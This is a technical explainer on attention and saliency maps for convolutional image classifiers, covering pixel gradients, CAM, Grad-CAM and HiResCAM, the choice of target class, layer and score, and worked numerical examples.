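# Attention maps for convolutional networks, from one layer to several layers combined

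## What does it mean to say that a convolutional network attends to part of an image?

An attention map, often called a saliency map, is a heatmap over an image that scores each region by its importance for one output of a neural network. Researchers compute them after training, most often for convolutional networks, a long-established kind of image classifier. They usually do this to find out which parts of the image led to the output, for example whether a network labeled a photograph "cat" because of the cat or because of the sofa under it.

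Saying that the network "attends" to the cat is slightly misleading shorthand, because a convolutional network runs the same arithmetic over every part of every image. The output depends more on the pixels in some regions than in others, and an attention map is an estimate of that dependence.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across this grid. At each position a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. A "3 by 3" filter on a colour image has 27 weights, because it spans all three colours, and it uses the same 27 weights at every position (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*).

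The results, arranged by position, form a new grid called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, one per channel, and each filter in the next layer spans all 64. Training sets the filters' weights, and filters in the first layer often become detectors of edges and blobs.

Between convolutions, the network applies ReLU and max pooling. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Max pooling divides each feature map into small blocks, typically 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest value in each, which halves the height and width. Networks usually add channels as the grid shrinks. Halving a 224 by 224 grid five times reduces it to 7 by 7.

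The last stage turns the final feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit, which this reference writes as S_c(x) for class c and image x. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

A probability therefore depends on every logit at once. For example, if the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the cat's probability is 0.87. If the dog logit falls to 0, the cat's probability rises to 0.96, even though the cat logit is still 4.

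Most attention maps also need the gradient, which is how much a score changes per small change in a value that feeds into it. If raising one pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the cat logit by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, works backwards from the logit through each layer and computes the gradients for all 150,528 input numbers in a single pass. That pass also produces the gradient for every value in every feature map, and maps at the hidden layers use these gradients.

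### One image, many maps

For a fixed network and method, an attention map depends on the image x, the target c and the target layer l. The target is the output being examined, usually one class logit. The target layer supplies the feature maps used in the calculation. M(x, c, l) denotes the resulting heatmap, enlarged to the size of the image if necessary.

"Where the network attends" has a definite meaning only for a given class c and layer l. A network with 13 convolutional layers and 1,000 classes has 13,000 attention maps for a single photograph, one for each pair of layer and class. The user can choose any class for c, including one the network did not predict, such as "dog" for a picture that the network labels "cat". If the user does not specify c, it defaults to the predicted class, which is the one with the highest logit.

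"Attention" has a different meaning in transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many newer image models. A transformer working on an image calculates weights that set how much each patch draws on every other patch, and it uses these weights to produce its output. People also call a picture of these weights an attention map. M(x, c, l), by contrast, is a measurement that an analyst takes afterwards, and the network doesn't need an attention component to have one. Vision scientists use "saliency map" for a map of where people's eyes settle, which they record with eye-trackers. A network's heatmap may resemble such a map, but it is calculated without any data on where people look.

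### The gradient at each pixel

The oldest form of attention map in common use reads the network at the input itself, which the notation can express as l = 0. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There the size of a pixel's weight tells how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients of the class score. For the pixel in row i and column j, with k running over the three colours, their map is

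M(x, c, 0) at (i, j) = max over k of |∂S_c/∂x_ijk|

Computing the saliency map takes one backward pass and no labels beyond those used in training. Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards its sign, so the map highlights a pixel equally whether brightening it would raise or lower the cat score.

"Oldest" needs some qualification, because Simonyan and colleagues credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. A month before Simonyan and colleagues' paper appeared, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had also addressed the same question more directly in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, by covering parts of the image and recording how the classifier's output changed.

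Simonyan and colleagues deliberately used the logit rather than the softmax probability. They explained why for a related technique, which generates an artificial image with a high score for a chosen class. A probability can rise because the other classes' scores fall, as in the cat example above, and they wanted the procedure to focus on the chosen class. They also tried the probability and found the resulting images less distinct. The same reasoning applies to maps, since the gradient of a probability mixes the gradients of all the logits.

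These maps are related to the object's location to some extent. Simonyan and colleagues took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background's, then used a standard segmentation algorithm to label the rest. They added this colour step because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4% of test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but unlike their method, it was trained on marked object positions.

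*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) also stresses that a gradient measures the effect of infinitesimal changes, whereas the natural question is what would happen if a feature were absent. The answers can differ completely. Suppose a score rises with the amount of visible fur until it reaches a ceiling. On a very furry cat the gradient is zero, because slightly more or less fur changes nothing, yet removing all the fur would reduce the score to zero.

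### Why the pixel map looks noisy

A pixel-gradient map is likely to disappoint anyone plotting one for the first time, because its bright specks cluster only loosely around the object and also scatter over plain background. Backpropagation computes the slope of the score at that image exactly, so the specks are not errors in the calculation. Researchers disagree about why the slope is so irregular and whether the irregularity is worth knowing about.

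Part of the explanation is mathematical. ReLU and max pooling make the score a piecewise linear function of the image, so the gradient jumps wherever the image crosses from one linear piece to the next. Differentiation adds to the problem. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) contains a theorem that the gradient amplifies high-frequency features. Even a small fluctuation in the score can have a steep slope if it occurs over a short enough distance.

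Max pooling adds its own pattern to the gradients. In a 2 by 2 max-pooling block, backpropagation sends the entire gradient to the largest of the four values and zero to the other three. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found checkerboard patterns in the gradients of a ResNet50, a common convolutional network, after max pooling. They saw a similar build-up of fine-grained signal in an untrained copy, and much less when they used average pooling instead. So at least some of this fine-grained signal comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned.

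In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed another cause, the failure of networks to filter out irrelevant features. These features pass through ReLU and keep the gradient nonzero in unimportant parts of the image. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class, but the saliency maps were still nonzero there, and the researchers concluded that such maps can be untruthful.

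That conclusion seems too strong. A nonzero gradient on the patch means that the logit changes when the patch does. The network responds slightly to the patch even though it is useless for the task, so the map may be correct to show that sensitivity. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) defend something close to this reading in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that differed only in how much the sharp corner in ReLU was rounded off. Networks with a sharper corner produced grainier maps on all three datasets in the comparison. In their account, the grain reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, and methods that smooth it away describe a somewhat different network.

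Muzellec and colleagues, however, found that the gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well after they removed its high frequencies, which suggests that the fine detail matters little. It is still uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025).

Whatever the grain means, it varies with training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to provoke the largest error. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks had clearly sparser pixel-gradient maps, with a concentration index of 0.68 against 0.49 (higher means that fewer pixels hold most of the total). The networks with sparser maps were also less accurate on normal images, at 80.5% against 90.9%.

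The popular remedy, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov and colleagues, 2017), leaves the network unchanged. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this for many noisy copies and averages the results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies. Averaging largely cancels the jumps, but the resulting map describes a neighbourhood of images rather than a single image, as the plain gradient does. Grad-CAM avoids the problem by computing its map at a deeper layer instead of at the pixels, usually at the last convolutional layer. The grid there is small, so the map is smooth.

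### Laying a coarse grid over the image

A map from a hidden layer has the dimensions of that layer's grid, so it has to be upsampled to the size of the photograph. With a 224 by 224 input and a 7 by 7 grid, each of the 49 cells covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Upsampling usually works by interpolation, which blends each cell's value into its neighbours'. This blending produces the soft contours of a typical published heatmap. Even if an edge seems to follow an ear closely, the full-size map in this example is computed from only 49 numbers.

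A cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, is also much larger than the square beneath the cell. Birchfield notes that two stacked 3 by 3 convolutions cover the same area as a single 5 by 5 one. A filter k cells wide adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the width of the field, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of the filter's input. Each pooling step doubles j, so later layers add much more.

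One example is VGG-16, a well-known network from 2014. It has thirteen 3 by 3 convolutional layers in groups of two, two, three, three and three, with 2 by 2 max pooling after each group. The width of the receptive field after each pooling step is as follows.

| After pooling step | Grid | Pixels beneath one cell | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 × 2 | 6 × 6 |
| 2 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 16 × 16 |
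| 3 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 44 × 44 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 100 × 100 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 212 × 212 |

A cell in the last grid can depend on a region about 44 times the area where the heatmap draws it. For the middle cell, this region, called its receptive field, covers roughly 90% of the photograph. But the pixels in a receptive field do not all have equal influence. In a stack of two 3 by 3 layers, the central pixel reaches the output by nine routes and a corner pixel by only one, so influence tends to be strongest near the middle unless the weights favour the edges.

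Every method that reads a hidden layer and draws the result on the image assumes that a cell's value belongs to the pixels beneath it. The pixel gradient doesn't need this assumption because each of its values already belongs to a pixel. At deeper layers the assumption is partly justified, because the same filters run everywhere and position in the grid therefore follows position in the image. If an object moves 32 pixels to the right, the activations it produces in the 7 by 7 grid move one cell, except near the borders. But a cell's value can also depend on pixels outside the area beneath it. A cell over a sofa can hold a large value because of a cat beside the sofa, and in bad cases the map highlights a region that the network did not use at all.

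## How is a map computed for a chosen class at a chosen layer?

A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, but an attention map has only one value per cell. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, produces 512 feature maps per image, each with 14 by 14 values. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor Grad-CAM both combine these into a single grid by multiplying each feature map by a weight that depends on the class and adding up the results. The two methods differ mainly in where the weights come from.

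### Class activation mapping

In some networks the weights already exist. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses networks that end with global average pooling and a single linear layer. The pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its mean, and the linear layer turns these means into logits.

Let A_k(i, j) be the value of channel k at row i and column j, and let Z be the number of cells in the grid. The pooled value of channel k is

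F_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

and the logit for class c is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

where w_k^c is the weight that connects channel k to class c. Putting the first formula into the second and swapping the order of the sums gives

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k^c A_k(i, j) ]

The expression in brackets has one value for each cell. That grid of values is the class activation map:

M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c A_k(i, j)

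So the logit is exactly the mean of the map. Setting every channel to zero at one cell would lower the logit by that cell's map value divided by Z. Few attention maps have such a precise meaning, though it applies only to cells of the last grid, not to the pixels beneath them.

A linear layer normally also adds a constant, the bias, to each logit. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and reported little or no effect on classification.

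CAM requires an architecture that most networks of the time lacked, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify three well-known networks. They removed the fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels followed by average pooling, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The top-1 error (how often the network's first guess is wrong) rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older network. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

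In return, the maps located objects better. With five guesses per image, the modified VGG failed to name and box the object on 45.1% of ImageNet validation images, against 51.5% for pixel gradients on the original VGG. The type of pooling mattered a little. With global max pooling, a network can score highly from one distinctive part of an object, whereas with average pooling every part that fits the class adds to the score. In a GoogLeNet network, switching from average to max pooling left classification almost unchanged but raised the localisation error from 43.0% to 45.3%.

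### Grad-CAM, step by step

The original VGG-16 has three fully connected layers between its last feature maps and its logits, so no single weight connects a channel to a class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses an average gradient instead.

1. Run the image forward through the network and store the feature maps A_k of the target layer.
2. Choose the target, usually the logit S_c of one class.
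3. Backpropagate from the target to the target layer. This gives the gradient ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j) for every channel and every cell.
4. Average each channel's gradients over the grid to get one weight per channel: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j).
5. Add up the weighted feature maps: Σ_k α_k^c A_k(i, j).
6. Apply ReLU to the sum.
7. Upsample the grid to the size of the image.
8. Normalise the values, typically to run from 0 to 1, and draw them in colour over the image.

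This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no retraining. It also works at any convolutional layer, whereas CAM's weights exist only for the layer just before pooling. Selvaraju and colleagues recommended the last convolutional layer, reasoning that it combines information about objects with information about position.

Step 4 is a simplification because averaging a channel's gradient over the grid discards how it varies between cells. For example, the gradient can be large in one corner and negative in another. Some later weighting rules keep a separate gradient for each cell.

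Step 6 applies the ReLU so that the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that negative cells probably belong to other classes. When they removed the ReLU, the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

They also tried replacing each gradient with its absolute value, which lowered the error slightly, to 58.2%, though the maps looked somewhat worse. Their explanation is that most ImageNet photographs contain only one of the classes. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark by finding the object, whether or not its maps distinguish between classes.

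### Where the two methods agree

For a network of the kind CAM requires, the gradient in step 3 is easy to work out. Raising one cell of channel k by a small amount raises the channel's mean by 1/Z of that amount, and the logit by w_k^c/Z of it. The gradient is therefore w_k^c/Z at every cell. Averaging identical values changes nothing, so α_k^c = w_k^c/Z and

Σ_k α_k^c A_k(i, j) = M_c(i, j)/Z

Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by the number of cells. The main text of *Grad-CAM* treats the two sets of weights as equal, and an appendix derives this factor. Normalising the map removes it.

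The localisation results are also close. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a lower top-1 localisation error than CAM (56.5% against 57.2%), but CAM had a lower top-5 error (45.1% against 46.4%). Grad-CAM's practical advantage is that it explains the network people use rather than a retrained, slightly less accurate substitute.

### An example with a cat and a dog

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, each a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 has a 4 at the top left, channel 2 has a 2 at the bottom right, and every other value is 0. Average pooling reduces the channels to 1 and 0.5.

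The cat's weights for the two channels are 1 and −0.5, and the dog's are 0.2 and 2. The logits are

S_cat = 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75

S_dog = 0.2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2

so the network predicts "dog". The maps below leave out the two empty cells, which are zero throughout. In each pair of numbers, the top left comes first and the bottom right second.

| Target | CAM | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Grad-CAM after ReLU and normalisation |
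|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (predicted) | 0.8, 4 | 0.2, 1 | 0.2, 1 |
| Cat (specified) | 4, −1 | 1, −0.25 | 1, 0 |

The dog's map highlights mainly the bottom right, and the cat's map highlights only the top left. Both maps come from the same forward pass. The top left holds strong evidence for a cat, but someone who saw only the dog's map might conclude that the network hardly responded to that corner.

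The example also suggests a second reason why leaving out the ReLU hurt localisation so much. If the cat's CAM map is rescaled so that its lowest value, −1, becomes 0 and its highest, 4, becomes 1, the two empty cells rise from 0 to 0.2. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around cells above 15% of the maximum, so the empty cells would count as part of the cat. Whether this happened in their test depends on how they rescaled the maps.

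### What normalisation hides

A third class, "truck", has weights of 0.1 and −2. Its logit is 0.1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.9, by far the lowest of the three. Before the ReLU, its Grad-CAM map is 0.1 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right. The ReLU removes the −1 and normalisation scales the 0.1 to 1, so the final map is identical to the cat's.

The heatmap for a class with almost no support can look as strong as the heatmap for a class with a lot. The ReLU removes the evidence against the truck, and normalisation scales up the little evidence for it. Differences in strength between images can also disappear. If fog reduced all of a photograph's feature maps to a tenth of their strength, its heatmaps would look the same.

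A map's values before normalisation contain useful information about strength. Selvaraju and colleagues used them in the pointing game, which tests whether the brightest point of a map falls on the right object. They computed maps for a network's five most likely classes and let each method reject a class if the highest value in its map was below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a success. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.6% of cases, compared with 60.3% for an earlier method, c-MWP.

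In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person would not notice, but VGG-16 now assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10^−20. Grad-CAM still highlighted the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat", which they took as a sign that the method is robust. But this also means that a heatmap can outline an object to which the network assigns almost no probability. The low probability shows only that the boxer's logit was about 46 below the airliner's, and the boxer's logit itself may have changed very little.

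Publishing the heatmap with the class's logit, its probability and the map's highest value before normalisation would prevent most of this confusion and requires no extra computation.

### The predicted class, the true class or another one

Mapping several classes for the same image is often worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues computed maps for the five most likely classes of a photograph labelled "dome". The map for "dome" covered the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

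If the user names no class, MONAI, a library for medical imaging, uses the class with the largest output for each image, according to its source code. The package pytorch-grad-cam, which computes attention maps, does the same, according to the *Introduction* in its documentation. This default is sensible for a single image but can cause problems in comparisons. If two networks predict different classes for a photograph, their default maps are for different classes, so the maps may differ even if both networks rely on the same regions for each class.

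By default, MONAI also normalises the map in reverse, so the largest value becomes 0 and the smallest becomes 1. On an ordinary colour scale, the most important region then looks like the least important. Another default is to take the target from the model's output. If the model's last layer is a softmax, the target is therefore a probability instead of a logit, even though the code that requests the map is the same.

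When a network misclassifies an image, the map can be computed for either the predicted class or the true one. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, argues for the predicted class. A map for the true class mixes up the quality of the explanation method with the accuracy of the network, and the true class is often unknown outside a test set. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 network labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead". The map for "hammerhead" highlighted the tail, whereas the map for a correctly classified tiger shark covered the whole body. Cai suggests that the tail looked like a hammerhead's. That may be right, but it is a guess, because the heatmap shows only where the evidence is.

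Cai's argument is convincing for evaluating explanation methods, but to understand an error it is better to map both the predicted class and the correct one. Suppose the photograph in the cat and dog example shows a cat. The dog's map shows which region produced the winning score. The cat's map shows that the network also found evidence for the cat, at the top left, but scored the dog higher. If the cat's map had very low values before normalisation, that would suggest the network had failed to detect the cat at all. Selvaraju and colleagues mapped both classes when they examined VGG-16's errors, and found that some seemingly absurd mistakes had understandable causes, including ambiguities in the ImageNet labels.

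### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. There is also a serious case for using probabilities.

Let L_c be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class c, before the ReLU. Cai proves that the map for the probability P_c is

P_c Σ_d P_d (L_c − L_d)

where d runs over all the other classes. In words, the probability map compares class c with each rival in turn and gives the most weight to the most likely rivals. This holds at any target layer.

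If cat and dog are the only classes, their probabilities in the example are 0.39 and 0.61. The dog's probability map is 0.24 × (L_dog − L_cat), which is −0.19 at the top left and 0.30 at the bottom right. After the ReLU, only the bottom right remains. The logit map also gave the top left a value of 0.2, because channel 1 raises the dog's score a little. But channel 1 raises the cat's score five times as much, so it makes "dog" less likely. Cai shows the same effect in a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the boxer as well when the target was the tiger cat's logit, but not when it was the tiger cat's probability.

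Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, raise a deeper objection to logits. Adding the same amount to every logit, even an amount that varies from image to image, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the logit map. Suppose the network in the example adds the mean of channel 1 to both logits. The cat's weight for channel 1 becomes 2 and the dog's becomes 1.2. The probabilities and the probability map stay the same, but the dog's logit map is now 1.2 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right, so its brightest cell has moved to the cat's corner.

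Training rarely rules this out, because the usual loss function depends only on the probabilities. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made a change of this kind to a VGG-19 network. The logit maps then highlighted the top left corner of the image, while every prediction stayed the same. They designed the change to have this effect, so we can't infer from it how large the arbitrary part of a logit is in networks trained in the ordinary way.

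When the network is almost certain, the whole probability map shrinks towards zero, because P_c is close to 1 and every other P_d is close to 0. Cai's example is a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10^−15. The logit map highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

Normalisation can enlarge a small map, but it cannot recover a gradient that is computed as zero. In the common 32-bit format, a probability P_c close enough to 1 rounds to exactly 1, so its gradient with respect to its own logit, P_c(1 − P_c), comes out as zero. With unlimited precision, the gradient would stay above zero and normalisation would work.

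Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability P_c. This made hardly any visible difference in their Grad-CAM example, because the gradient of log P_c is the gradient of P_c divided by P_c. The two maps therefore differ only by a constant factor, which normalisation removes. The logarithm helps when P_c is close to 0, where it cancels the tiny factor in front of the sum, but not when P_c is close to 1.

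Cai's solution is to add the two and use S_c + log P_c as the target. The resulting map is

L_c + Σ_d P_d (L_c − L_d)

When the network is nearly certain, the second part becomes negligible, leaving the ordinary logit map. This worked on both the axolotl and tiger cat images. But the target still contains a plain logit, so Lerma and Lucas's objection still applies.

The experimental evidence on whether to use logits or probabilities is limited and mixed. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but allow that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, because its gradients can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports tests in which CAM-type methods tended to perform better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path of images did better with logits. It also notes that attribution methods often do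 not distinguish clearly between the two. A reader of a published heatmap may therefore be unable to tell which one it shows.

### The difference between two classes

Often the useful question is why the network chose one class over a particular alternative. For that, the target can be a difference of logits:

S_c − λ S_d

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary logit target, and with λ = 1 it is the full difference between the two classes' logits. *Finer-CAM* (2025) uses this target to distinguish classes that look alike. Its examples include the blue grosbeak and the grandala, birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted mostly the body, which does little to separate them. The new target works with several CAM-type methods and requires no other change to them.

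The full difference avoids both problems. Any amount that the network adds to both logits cancels out, and the gradient doesn't shrink when the network is certain. In the example, the target S_dog − S_cat gives −0.8 at the top left and 1.25 at the bottom right, the same pattern as the dog's probability map. With two classes the patterns always match, because only one rival appears in Cai's formula. With a thousand classes they can differ considerably, and the user has to choose which rival to subtract. That seems reasonable, since "why a grosbeak and not a grandala?" is a clearer question than "why a grosbeak?"

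A simpler variation reverses the sign of the target. Selvaraju and colleagues used −S_c to find regions that count against a class, and called the result a counterfactual explanation. For the cat, this map highlights only the bottom right, with a value of 0.25 before normalisation. This is exactly the evidence that the ReLU removed from the cat's ordinary map.

### Targets that are not classes

The target in Grad-CAM can be a class score or any other single number that the network computes differentiably from the feature maps.

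Selvaraju and colleagues applied this method to a network that writes captions, using the log probability of the whole caption as the target. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the map highlighted both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption did not mention. They also applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 answers. When asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the network relied on the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red". When they specified "yellow" as the target, the map moved to the yellow cap, and for "yellow and red" it covered the whole hydrant.

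Some image classifiers replace the final layers with other statistical tools, so their maps need different targets. In *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, Omae and Takahashi (2025) compress a network's internal features by principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the features vary most, and compute a map for each direction. A second version explains the score of a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary. The score's sign determines the class, so they draw separate maps for regions that raise the score and regions that lower it.

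The documentation of pytorch-grad-cam also lists object detection, semantic segmentation and comparisons between images. For each of these, the user has to reduce a large output to one number. An object detector produces many boxes, each with its own class scores, so a natural target is the score of one box. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so the target might be the sum of the "cat" logits over a chosen group of pixels. If the group is the whole photograph, the map shows what leads the network to find cat anywhere in it. If the group is only the pixels of one ear, the map shows what leads the network to label that ear as cat, which may include the rest of the head.

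A network that produces embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images close together, may have no classes. In that case, the target can be the similarity between an image's embedding and a reference image's embedding. The map then highlights the parts of the image that make the two embeddings similar, and a different reference image can produce a different map.

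## Why does the map change with the layer, and which weighting rules suit early layers?

For the same image and class, Grad-CAM can produce very different maps at different layers. At the last convolutional layer, it usually produces a smooth blob over the object. At an early layer, it tends to highlight edges all over the image, including many unrelated to the class. The maps differ partly because early layers hold different information from late ones, and partly because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which works much better at late layers than at early ones.

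### What changes with depth

The most visible difference between layers is the size of the grid. For a 224 by 224 image, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 56 by 56 as a typical grid for a shallow layer and 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 for a deep one. A 56 by 56 grid has 64 times as many cells as a 7 by 7 grid, so its map can in principle follow the outline of an ear instead of covering the whole head.

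Early cells also have small receptive fields, only 16 by 16 pixels in VGG-16's 56 by 56 grid, so an early map shows position much more reliably. But 16 by 16 pixels rarely show enough to tell a cat from a sofa. Filters at this depth respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these responses into detectors of object parts. A high value in a late channel can be strong evidence for a cat, while a high value in an early channel may only indicate a diagonal edge, which could just as well belong to a sofa or a window frame.

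The gradients change as well. In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, every cell of a channel in the last grid has the same gradient. One layer earlier, this is no longer true. Let A_k be the feature maps of the last layer and B_m those of the layer before it. Raising one cell of B_m affects the logit only through the filters that cover that cell, and only where the ReLU lets the change through:

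∂S_c/∂B_m(p) = Σ_k Σ_q ∂S_c/∂A_k(q) · on_k(q) · W_km(p − q)

Here q runs over the cells of the last grid whose filters cover cell p, and W_km holds the filter weights from channel m to channel k. The term on_k(q) is 1 if channel k is active at q and 0 if the ReLU has set it to zero. Away from the borders, only on_k(q) varies with position in this sum, and it depends on what the image shows around p. Each further step back adds another pattern of active and inactive cells, as does max pooling.

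Suppose an early channel responds to diagonal edges. A stronger response on a cat's ear may raise the cat logit by activating later ear detectors, while a stronger response on the arm of a sofa may lower it by activating later sofa detectors. The channel's gradient is then positive on the ear and negative on the sofa. Its average over all 3,136 cells could have either sign and is a poor description of the gradient at either place.

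Researchers call gradients "shattered" when they vary highly irregularly from cell to cell. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) discusses this problem in shallow layers, but argues that shallow feature maps still contain fine-grained information about objects, though with more noise. If so, early layers are worth using, provided the method can handle their gradients.

*DeepMerge* (Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) includes a small illustration of the effect of depth. Its network, tiny by current standards, classifies simulated 75 by 75 pixel images of galaxies as merging or not merging, and was right on 79% of noise-free test images. Its three convolutional layers have the following dimensions before pooling. The receptive fields follow from the filter sizes.

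| Layer | Grid | Channels | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 × 75 | 8 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 37 × 37 | 16 | 10 × 10 |
| 3 | 18 × 18 | 32 | 20 × 20 |

One paper computed a Grad-CAM map at each layer for a single noise-free image. Localisation improved from the first layer to the third, and the paper concluded that the target layer should be close to the output.

This is weak evidence because it comes from one image judged by eye. The network is also unusual because even a cell in its last convolutional layer depends on only about 7% of the image. Three fully connected layers then combine information from different places. So even the best of the three maps shows where the network found local features, and the network mostly relates those features to each other after the layer used for the map.

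### How one weight per channel can mislead

Suppose a layer has two channels, each a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 is 10 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and its gradient is 1 in every cell. Channel 2 is 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Its gradient is −2 at the bottom right and 2 in the other three cells.

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient. Channel 1 gets a weight of 1, and channel 2 gets (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4, which is also 1. The map is therefore 10 at the top left and 4 at the bottom right.

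Multiplying each value by the gradient at its own position gives 10 and −8 instead. Strengthening channel 2 at the bottom right would lower the class score, so that cell counts against the class. Grad-CAM still gives the cell 0.4 after normalisation, well above the cut-off of 0.15 that Selvaraju and colleagues used for drawing boxes.

The error comes from the three gradients of 2, which describe what would happen if channel 2 became more active at cells where it is currently 0. They don't measure the effect of the 4 at the bottom right, but they outweigh the one gradient that does.

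Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe a general problem with Grad-CAM, which can only rescale or invert a channel's whole pattern of positive and negative values. It cannot treat the same channel as evidence for the class in one place and against it in another. This doesn't matter at the last layer of a network with average pooling, but it matters more at early layers, where the same edge detector responds to both the cat and the sofa.

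### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's solution is to leave out the averaging step. HiResCAM multiplies every value by its own gradient and adds up the products over the channels:

H_c(i, j) = Σ_k ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. HiResCAM costs no more to compute, since Grad-CAM already needs all these gradients.

For some networks, Draelos and Carin prove that the resulting map is faithful. Their proof covers networks that end in a single fully connected layer, which reads every cell of the last convolutional grid. The logit of such a network is

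S_c = Σ_k Σ_ij w_k^c(i, j) A_k(i, j) + b_c

where w_k^c(i, j) is the weight for channel k at that cell and b_c is the bias. The gradient of the logit with respect to A_k(i, j) is simply w_k^c(i, j), so

H_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c(i, j) A_k(i, j)

Before the ReLU, the map's cells sum to S_c − b_c, so each cell's value is exactly its contribution to the logit. If the two-channel example comes from such a network and the bias is 0, the logit is 10 − 8 = 2. The Grad-CAM values add up to 14, which doesn't correspond to anything in the calculation.

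How much this guarantee adds depends on the architecture. Many popular networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets in their usual forms, have average pooling before a single linear layer. For these networks, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map, apart from a constant factor, at the last convolutional layer, which is the one people normally use. If a network has several fully connected layers, as VGG-16 does, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either Grad-CAM or HiResCAM. HiResCAM is provably better only when the last grid goes into a single fully connected layer without being pooled first.

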